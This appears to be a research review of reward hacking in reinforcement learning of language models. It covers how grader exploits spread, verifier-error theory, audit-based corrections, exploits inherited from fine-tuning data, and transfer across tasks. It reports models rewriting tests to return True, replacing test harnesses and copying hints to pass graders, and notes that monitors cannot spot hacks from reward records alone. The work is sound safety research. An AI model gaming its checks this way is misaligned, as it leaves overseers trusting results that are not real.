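The table shows the results of both formulas for a task with a pass-or-fail score, keeping $w$ at 0.2, the rate of the added feature at 5% and the FPR at 0.6. It also shows the values without dividing by the standard deviation.

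| Share of responses that pass | Added, divided | Added, not divided | Substituting, divided | Substituting, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| 98% | 1.7 | 0.2 | −2.7 | −0.38 |

With division, an added reward has the largest effect on very easy and very hard tasks, as in the exercise task, while the effect of a substituting reward falls steadily as the task gets easier, as in the runs with judges. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) notes that the division gives extra weight to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For a substituting exploit, this weight can make the push larger but cannot change its direction, so the exploit still does worse on easy tasks when the trainer leaves out the division. Lyu and colleagues calculate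 that accepted responses would in that case have advantages of 0.77 to 0.81 on the hard pool and 0.33 to 0.39 on the easy one.

The formula for substituting rewards does not fully explain the result for the easy pool. A pattern in 4% of the fine-tuning examples appeared in about 4% of the responses, so an exposure of 9.4 implies that the judge accepted that pattern about 90% of the time, well above the overall acceptance rate of 61% to 67%. The expected advantage of such a pattern is about 0.5 at $q=0.65$, compared with 1.75 at $q=0.2$. This smaller advantage should slow exploitation but not prevent it. Perhaps the policy improved at the easy problems before the pattern could spread. If $q$ rose to 0.85, for example, the advantage would fall to 0.14.

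### The normalisation in the keyword runs

Without the normalising division, the gap for an added reward is $w$, and the expected push in the one-logit model is $w\,p(1-p)$ whether or not the visible score varies. If normalisation is the right explanation, "competing gradients" is a property of the algorithm, and a trainer that doesn't divide should not show it.

Li does not say how the keyword runs calculated advantages, but they probably did not normalise them by division. Prime Intellect's trainer did not do so by default in May 2026, when the results appeared, and Prime Intellect's November documentation gives the same default. Prime Intellect also lists no option for normalising advantages among its settings for hosted runs, though Li could still have used a custom function to do it.

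If the runs used the default, the formula with division cannot explain why difficulty mattered for "silver". The formula also predicts too large an effect. In the example above, the push in groups of eight would differ by a factor of about 3.4. In the runs, "silver" took an average of 45 steps to reach half the texts in the three settings with a flat visible score and 68 in the two where the model could improve, a ratio of 1.5.

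One alternative is that the word was not independent of the conditions. Adding "silver" to a sentence can make it too long, and a text that wanders off to silver hair or silver medals may miss a condition elsewhere. If texts with the word have a visible score lower by $c$ on average, the push becomes

$$\bigl[w-(1-w)\,c\bigr]\,p(1-p).$$

When the model always fails or always passes the task, whatever it writes, using the word doesn't lower its task reward, so $c$ is 0. When the task gives partial credit, using the word can lower the task reward. This makes $c$ positive and slows the exploit, with or without division.

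This would also fit the finding that "silver" spread later with seven conditions than with nine, which competing gradients left unexplained. Each condition is worth 1/9 of the visible score with nine conditions and 1/7 with seven, so breaking one lowers the score more with seven. Suppose $w$ is 0.3, a text with the word breaks one extra condition on average, and the time to exploitation is inversely proportional to the push. Given the 45 steps of the flat settings, exploitation should then take 61 steps with nine conditions and 68 with seven. Li observed 58 and 77. The agreement is encouraging, but the value of $w$ is a guess and there may be only one run per setting. Comparing the visible scores of early texts with and without the word in the logs could settle the question.

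The trainer might also create competition in other ways. By default, it discards rollouts with an advantage of zero and averages the update over the remaining tokens, according to the documentation from September and November. Suppose only one of the 16 groups in a batch contains "silver". If the visible score is flat, the other 15 groups have no differences in reward and drop out, so the "silver" group determines the whole update. If visible scores vary, all 16 groups remain and the "silver" group contributes a sixteenth of the update. Adam would have a similar effect because it rescales the gradient. Either mechanism would strengthen the bonus's effect on flat tasks even without division by the standard deviation, provided the trainer already worked this way in May.

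### Difficulty in programming tasks

Programming tasks are a useful check on the distinction because their exploits are usually substituting but often work nearly every time. In September 2026, Shouli Wang and colleagues published *CATCH*, a testbed for coding tasks with designed loopholes. Lyu and colleagues cite it as evidence that both the starting rate and the difficulty of earning reward affect when exploitation emerges.

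In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 992 LeetCode problems. The model could earn full reward by solving a problem or by replacing the function that ran the tests. On the hard set, the model initially solved 20% of problems, and all ten runs without a monitor ended in exploitation. On the easy set, it initially solved 49%, and six of ten such runs ended in exploitation, which started about 70 steps later on average.

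The runs divided advantages by their standard deviation. If the exploit always works, FPR is 1 and the formula for substituting rewards becomes $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is 2.0 at $q=0.20$ and 1.0 at $q=0.49$. The push is half as strong on the easy set but never negative, so exploitation should be slower there but not absent. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, by contrast, many strings worked less often than the policy's honest answers to easy problems. The formula alone does not explain why exploitation in *SimHack* began earlier when the easy problems came first than it did with many other orders, since a weaker push at the start should have delayed it.

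A weaker push toward exploitation does not fully explain the four easy runs without it, since extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little. The training penalty for moving away from the starting policy might have outweighed the weaker push. The 70-step figure is also an uncertain measure of timing, because Wong and colleagues count a run as exploiting once exploits outnumber correct solutions, and a model that solves more problems needs more exploits to reach that point.

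Skill at the intended task gives even less protection when an exploit works every time. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and the program that tested their solutions. Some models started using exploits after their progress on the puzzles levelled off, but others replaced correct solutions they had already been producing with exploits. As long as a model still fails some puzzles, an exploit that always passes earns more reward on average than an honest attempt.

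Difficulty can also raise the starting rate. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and noticed that it occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct answer. Evaluations of finished models show a similar tendency. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle and two puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and the rate of exploits rose with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used exploits on standard tasks but did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on harder versions with the same loopholes. These rates describe behaviour after training, so they don't directly measure how fast an exploit would spread. But if an untrained policy behaves the same way, harder problems give training more exploits to reinforce and make each one more valuable. A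 higher starting rate can't be the main cause in the runs with judges, because patterns with high exposure failed to spread on the easy pool.

### An experiment that could decide

Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the kind of hidden reward and the normalisation but keeps the model, the prompts and the word the same. It could use Li's exercise task, with a text passing if it meets enough conditions. The threshold would be set so that the untrained model passes about 2%, 50% or 98% of the time. In the added version, passing earns 0.8 and "silver" earns another 0.2. In the substituting version, a text with "silver" earns 1 with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise 0, whether or not it meets the conditions. Each version would run with and without division by the standard deviation.

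If normalisation causes the competition, the added bonus should spread fastest at 2% and 98% when the trainer divides, and at about the same speed in all three settings when it doesn't. The substituting exploit should spread fastest at 2% and not at all at 98%, whether or not the trainer divides. The filter for zero advantages should be off in these runs, since it could produce competition by itself. *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward separately before adding them, would be a useful further comparison because how much visible scores vary within a group should no longer matter.

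The three reward settings that matter here (pass rate, type of hidden reward and normalisation) make twelve combinations. The step counts in Li's three flat settings have a standard deviation of about seven. If repeated runs vary as much, eight runs per combination would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten steps. At Li's price of $0.64 a run, all 96 runs would cost about $61.

If the added bonus still spreads faster at the extremes without division or the filter, the normalisation is not the cause. The most likely causes would then be the optimiser and how much the word lowers the visible score. The same runs can be used to measure the drop in score, and replacing Adam with plain gradient steps would test the optimiser. If the substituting exploit takes over at a pass rate of 98%, the distinction between added and substituting rewards does not explain the results with judges,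 and the difference in problem sources would be worth examining.

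## How does an exploit grow and spread once training has found it?

A grader that only accepts or rejects gives the same reward to a correct answer and to an exploit that fools it. Once a policy produces both, the reward favours neither, but one can still displace the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the exploit gains. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

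They divide all responses into correct ones, wrongly accepted ones, which they call hacks, and rejected ones. The grader never changes and accepts every correct answer, so hacks are its only errors. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Write $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ for the probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses. The expected reward is then the acceptance rate $p = p_G + p_H$, and the *hacked share* $q = p_H/p$ is the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong. Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, correctness changes at the rate

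$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} = (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The share of correct responses rises when more responses are accepted and falls when hacks make up more of the accepted ones. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70%, and a third of the accepted responses are hacks at the start, so 40% of all responses are correct. If hacks grow to 40% of accepted responses, correctness still rises to 42%. If they grow to 50%, correctness falls to 35%, even though the reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

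The reward never falls under the exact gradient, so training raises the reward while lowering correctness whenever $p\,dq/dt$ exceeds $(1-q)\,dp/dt$. Moya and colleagues prove that this happens at some moment if and only if the run passes through a hackable pair of policies, where the later policy has higher reward and lower correctness. Their result gives a condition for training to move from one policy to the other, which the 2022 theorem on hackable pairs left open.

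### Hack bias and leakage

Whether the hacked share grows depends on the log-odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions of parameter change that raise the log-probability of each group fastest. Then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Bigl[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Bigr].$$

*Hack bias* is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so a larger share makes the update favour them more. *Leakage* can have either sign. The direction $s_G - s_N$ favours correct responses over rejected ones, as learning the task should. If moving in that direction also favours hacks over correct responses, leakage is positive and adds to the bias. If it does the opposite, leakage is negative and may outweigh the bias.

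The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own logit. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the log-odds of the hack relative to the correct response change at the rate $p(1-p)(2q-1)$. With a 30% chance of the correct response and a 20% chance of the hack, $q$ is 0.4 and the rate is −0.05. Swapping the two probabilities makes the rate +0.05. The more common of the two accepted responses becomes more likely relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward.

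In a language model, responses share parameters, and the sign of the leakage depends on which responses resemble each other. Moya and colleagues imitated this with eight prompts and 48 responses to each, 16 from each group. Each response had four features, and the policy's logits depended on them through four shared parameters. The first feature averaged 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones. The second averaged 1 for hacks, −1 for correct responses and $\mu$ for rejected ones, with $\mu$ set by the researchers. At the start of training, leakage is $-2(1+\mu)$ and hack bias is $4q$. The table shows the results when training started from an acceptance rate of two-thirds and a hacked share of 0.3. The starting rates in it are calculated from the equation.

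| $\mu$ of rejected responses | Leakage | Hack bias | Starting rate of change in $z$ | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | +0.49 | rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.04 | rose at first, fell later |
| +0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.40 | kept rising |

Only the rejected responses differed between rows, while the correct responses, the hacks and the reward stayed the same. At $\mu = 0.5$, the rejected responses resemble hacks more than correct responses, so moving away from them also moves the policy away from hacks. At $\mu = -1.5$, they lie on the far side of the correct responses from the hacks, so moving away from them moves the policy towards the hacks.

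At $\mu = -1$, rejected and correct responses look alike on the second feature, so leakage is zero and the hacked share grows from any starting value, though slowly if it starts small. An exploit like "{" may usually be close to this case. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem normally looks much more like a correct solution than like a lone bracket, so making failures rarer does little to make the bracket rarer relative to correct work.

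The starting policy also matters. With $\mu$ at −0.5, hack bias outweighs leakage once the hacked share exceeds 25%. In runs that started with a share of 10%, reward and correctness improved together. With a starting share of 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout. In the 30% run, leakage stayed near −1 while hack bias kept growing, so the pressure toward the exploit increased as it spread. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the ways a starting policy shapes training.

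The equation may also explain why some wrongly accepted answers never spread. If hacks and correct responses have the same average direction, $s_H - s_G$ is zero, and so are both terms. The assorted faulty programs that passed MBPP's few tests without spreading may be close to this case. A fake system message, by contrast, differs from honest work in a consistent way that training can amplify.

Moya and colleagues then checked whether hacks also take over in a language model trained with sampled gradients and the Adam optimiser. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40%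 rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the grader on 99.4% of test prompts but gave the correct answer on only 2.2%.

Correct responses and hacks made up equal shares of the fine-tuning mixture, and with three separate logits, neither would gain on the other from an equal start. Copying probably took over because it always passes, while attempts to apply the rules sometimes fail, and training that suppresses those failures also makes such attempts rarer. The experiment is good evidence of how completely an exploit can replace correct work, but not of how often that happens, because the hint and the mixture made the exploit very easy to find.

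### What a training record cannot reveal

A developer who saw only the rewards from that run would have thought it was a success, and more detailed logs of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of answer, A and B. The prompts, responses, rewards, gradients and parameter updates are identical whether both kinds are correct, only A is, or only B is, because training never uses information about which answers are correct.

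An alarm computed from this record therefore goes off just as often when there are no hacks as when B is a hack, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Knowing that exactly one kind is wrong does not help, because the record is the same whichever kind it is. No rule that uses only the record can guarantee that hacks become rarer without correct answers also becoming rarer. A rule that reduces B and preserves A does what the developer wants if B is the hack, but does the opposite if A is.

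The argument also covers penalties that keep a policy near its starting point. If $K$ is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference, their probabilities of a hack can differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore lets the probability rise or fall by up to ten percentage points. If the run starts at the reference and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the theory guarantees only that $K$ stays below $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance rate. At $p_0 = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.04$, that limit is 20, which is too high to restrict the hack probability, because $\sqrt{K/2}$ exceeds 1 once $K$ is above 2.

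Moya and colleagues also tried penalising the size of the reward gradient in their small simulated task, and judged each update under two opposite labellings of the accepted responses. No update at any recorded time reduced hacks while preserving correct answers under both labellings. With the heaviest penalty, updates did this under one labelling at less than a quarter of the recorded times and never under the other.

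These theorems assume that nothing is known about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. In practice, reading the responses can still help find exploits, because a person who sees "{" given as the answer to a mathematics problem knows that it is wrong, and a language model used as a monitor may detect the error too. The theorems rule out a general method for finding exploits from reward curves, variances or gradients alone. The measurements of variance and control have the same limit, since they show that a feature earns reward but not whether it should.

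### Correcting the update with audits

An *audit* reveals whether an accepted response is correct. Training can then lower the probability of every hack the audit finds, but this can also suppress correct answers because responses share parameters. In a version of the simulated task with a neural policy, such a correction at first lowered the probability of both hacks and correct answers.

Moya and colleagues therefore estimate the direction in which the hack probability rises fastest, subtract its component along the reward gradient, and move the policy against what remains. To first order, this correction does not affect the acceptance rate. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. Suppose hacks are growing at a rate of 0.04 and correct answers at 0.01. A correction of strength 0.06 changes these rates to −0.02 and +0.07,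 so acceptance still grows at 0.05.

The trainer does not need to audit every accepted response. If it audits each one with a probability of one quarter and gives every hack it finds four times the weight, the estimate is right on average. In the digit task, the model with the correction reached 97.2% correctness when the trainer audited all accepted responses and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them, compared with 2.2% without audits.

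The method's limit on hacking depends on how strong its correction is relative to the pressure towards hacks. If that pressure, measured as the uncorrected rate of change in $z$, never exceeds $D$, and a constant $\lambda\kappa$ measures the correction's strength, the bound on the hacked share approaches $D/(4\lambda\kappa)$ over a long run, so doubling the strength halves that level. The theorem assumes full audit coverage, although partial coverage can be enough if the audited hacks point in roughly the same direction as the rest. The theorem also assumes accurate audits, so a second grader with the same blind spot as the first would not help.

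Rare exploits are harder to correct in this way. In a batch of 256 responses with a hack rate of 1%, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses finds 0.64 hacks on average, and finds none in about 53% of batches. The digit task did not cover rare exploits, since 30% of its fine-tuning examples contained hacks.

### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

A policy may pick up its first exploits from another model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their arithmetic puzzles from o4-mini and kept those that passed the tests, a common way to clean such data. The filter had the same weakness as the reward, so it kept exploits that passed the tests. About 187 of the 15,599 remaining solutions (1.2%) were exploits.

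Only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on these solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to. These models hardly ever used an exploit at first, but several began to within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at exploitation rates of 80 to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Checking the fine-tuned models' ordinary behaviour before reinforcement learning would have revealed little of this.

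The same data did not have this effect on every model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the smaller models had seen too few exploits, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% exploits. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three sets, and did so sooner when the proportion was higher. With 5% exploits, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached between 45% and 52% with the larger proportions.

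They conclude that the proportion of exploits matters, since the size of the set was constant. But in a set of constant size, the number of exploits rises with the proportion, so this test can't separate the two. A comparison with their main experiment supports the conclusion better. Llama-3.2-3B was trained on about 187 exploits there and stayed below 20%, but it reached about 80% with 100 exploits in the smaller set. The larger set contained far more honest solutions, which would have kept the exploits a small part of what the model learned to do.

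Fine-tuning may also influence which exploit spreads. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that it returned "True". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered its exploit by reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach and never altered the test. This fits the idea that the 7B model copied its method from o4-mini, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

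### Spread to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the trained models' behaviour carried over to ordinary programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCode. The models could see at most three of each problem's tests. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The researchers report that exploitation learned on the puzzles transferred to HumanEval, and that reinforcement learning strengthened the transfer.

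These exploits differ in form from the ones that training rewarded, since hard-coding an expected output is a different action from rewriting a test file. The model therefore seems to have learned something broader than a particular edit. But the tasks are still similar, because both involve writing Python that a program checks. This transfer doesn't show that a model trained to cheat on puzzles would also cheat in, say, a conversation about health.

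Shared parameters make some transfer likely, and *SimHack* had to model transfer between prompts to predict onset. But a general readiness to exploit tests has no fixed form, so it is harder to measure across tasks than a string like "silver", which is easy to count. The *behavioral selection model*, an informal account of how training shapes a model's motivations, describes such dispositions as cognitive patterns. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI that influences its actions, possibly only in certain contexts (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, and the outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was beforehand.

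For hidden features, these two components correspond roughly to the reward advantage and the starting rate. The account does not quantify how far one can make up for a lack of the other. *Physics of RL* turns this account into a mathematical toy model of when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over behaviours that earn high reward without such reasoning. According to Puria's (2026) summary in *Puria's Shortform*, a model can act on several motivations in each domain, and each motivation leads to behaviours with some expected reward. Training makes the model more skilled at highly rewarded behaviours and strengthens the motivations behind them while weakening competing ones. Both effects carry over more strongly to domains that are more similar.

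In this toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if the training tasks are more diverse. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and diversity are both on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying diversity by a roughly constant factor. Diversity should help because, in the one-logit model, updates from different environments can add up. Suppose a trick that works in only one of 100 environments has a starting rate of 1% there, while a habit of working out what the grader checks has a rate of 0.1% everywhere and earns the same bonus. The trick gets a push proportional to 0.01. The habit gets 0.001 from each environment, which adds up to 0.1 if the updates transfer fully. If nothing transfers, the habit gets only a tenth of the trick's push in the environment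 they share.

The toy model also allows for differences in how quickly a motivation's skill improves with practice, which a comment on *Physics of RL* calls "learnability". A motivation that earns little reward early on can overtake its rivals if its skill improves faster. This may be relevant to the small models that learned to alter their evaluator after mostly failing at first.

Neither account measures these pressures in a real training run. For a policy that can move probability directly from one response to another, the pressure on a trait is easy to calculate. The trait's rate $\rho$ changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward,

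$$\rho(1-\rho)\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\bigr),$$

where the bracket contains the average rewards of responses to the same prompt with and without the trait. If 10% of responses mention the grader, and they average 0.60 against 0.50 for the rest, the covariance is 0.009. It is positive even if mentioning the grader earns nothing and merely accompanies something that does, as "iron" may have accompanied "Tuesday" in the forest stories. In a language model, this number is incomplete, because shared parameters also let responses without the trait affect its rate.

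Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it empirically across several training pipelines and models. The equation for hack bias and leakage gives a comparable description of a single trait, being wrongly accepted, but using it requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

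The formal framework offers a way to measure why an exploit spreads, which researchers have so far argued about in mostly qualitative terms. An exploit may spread because it earns reward or because it resembles honest work that does. Apollo Research wants these measurements to guide interventions that address the cause. If the exploit's own reward drives its growth, correcting the grader removes the pressure. If resemblance to rewarded work contributes, some of the pressure remains after the grader stops accepting the exploit, and the developer may also have to change the training tasks or the fine-tuning data.
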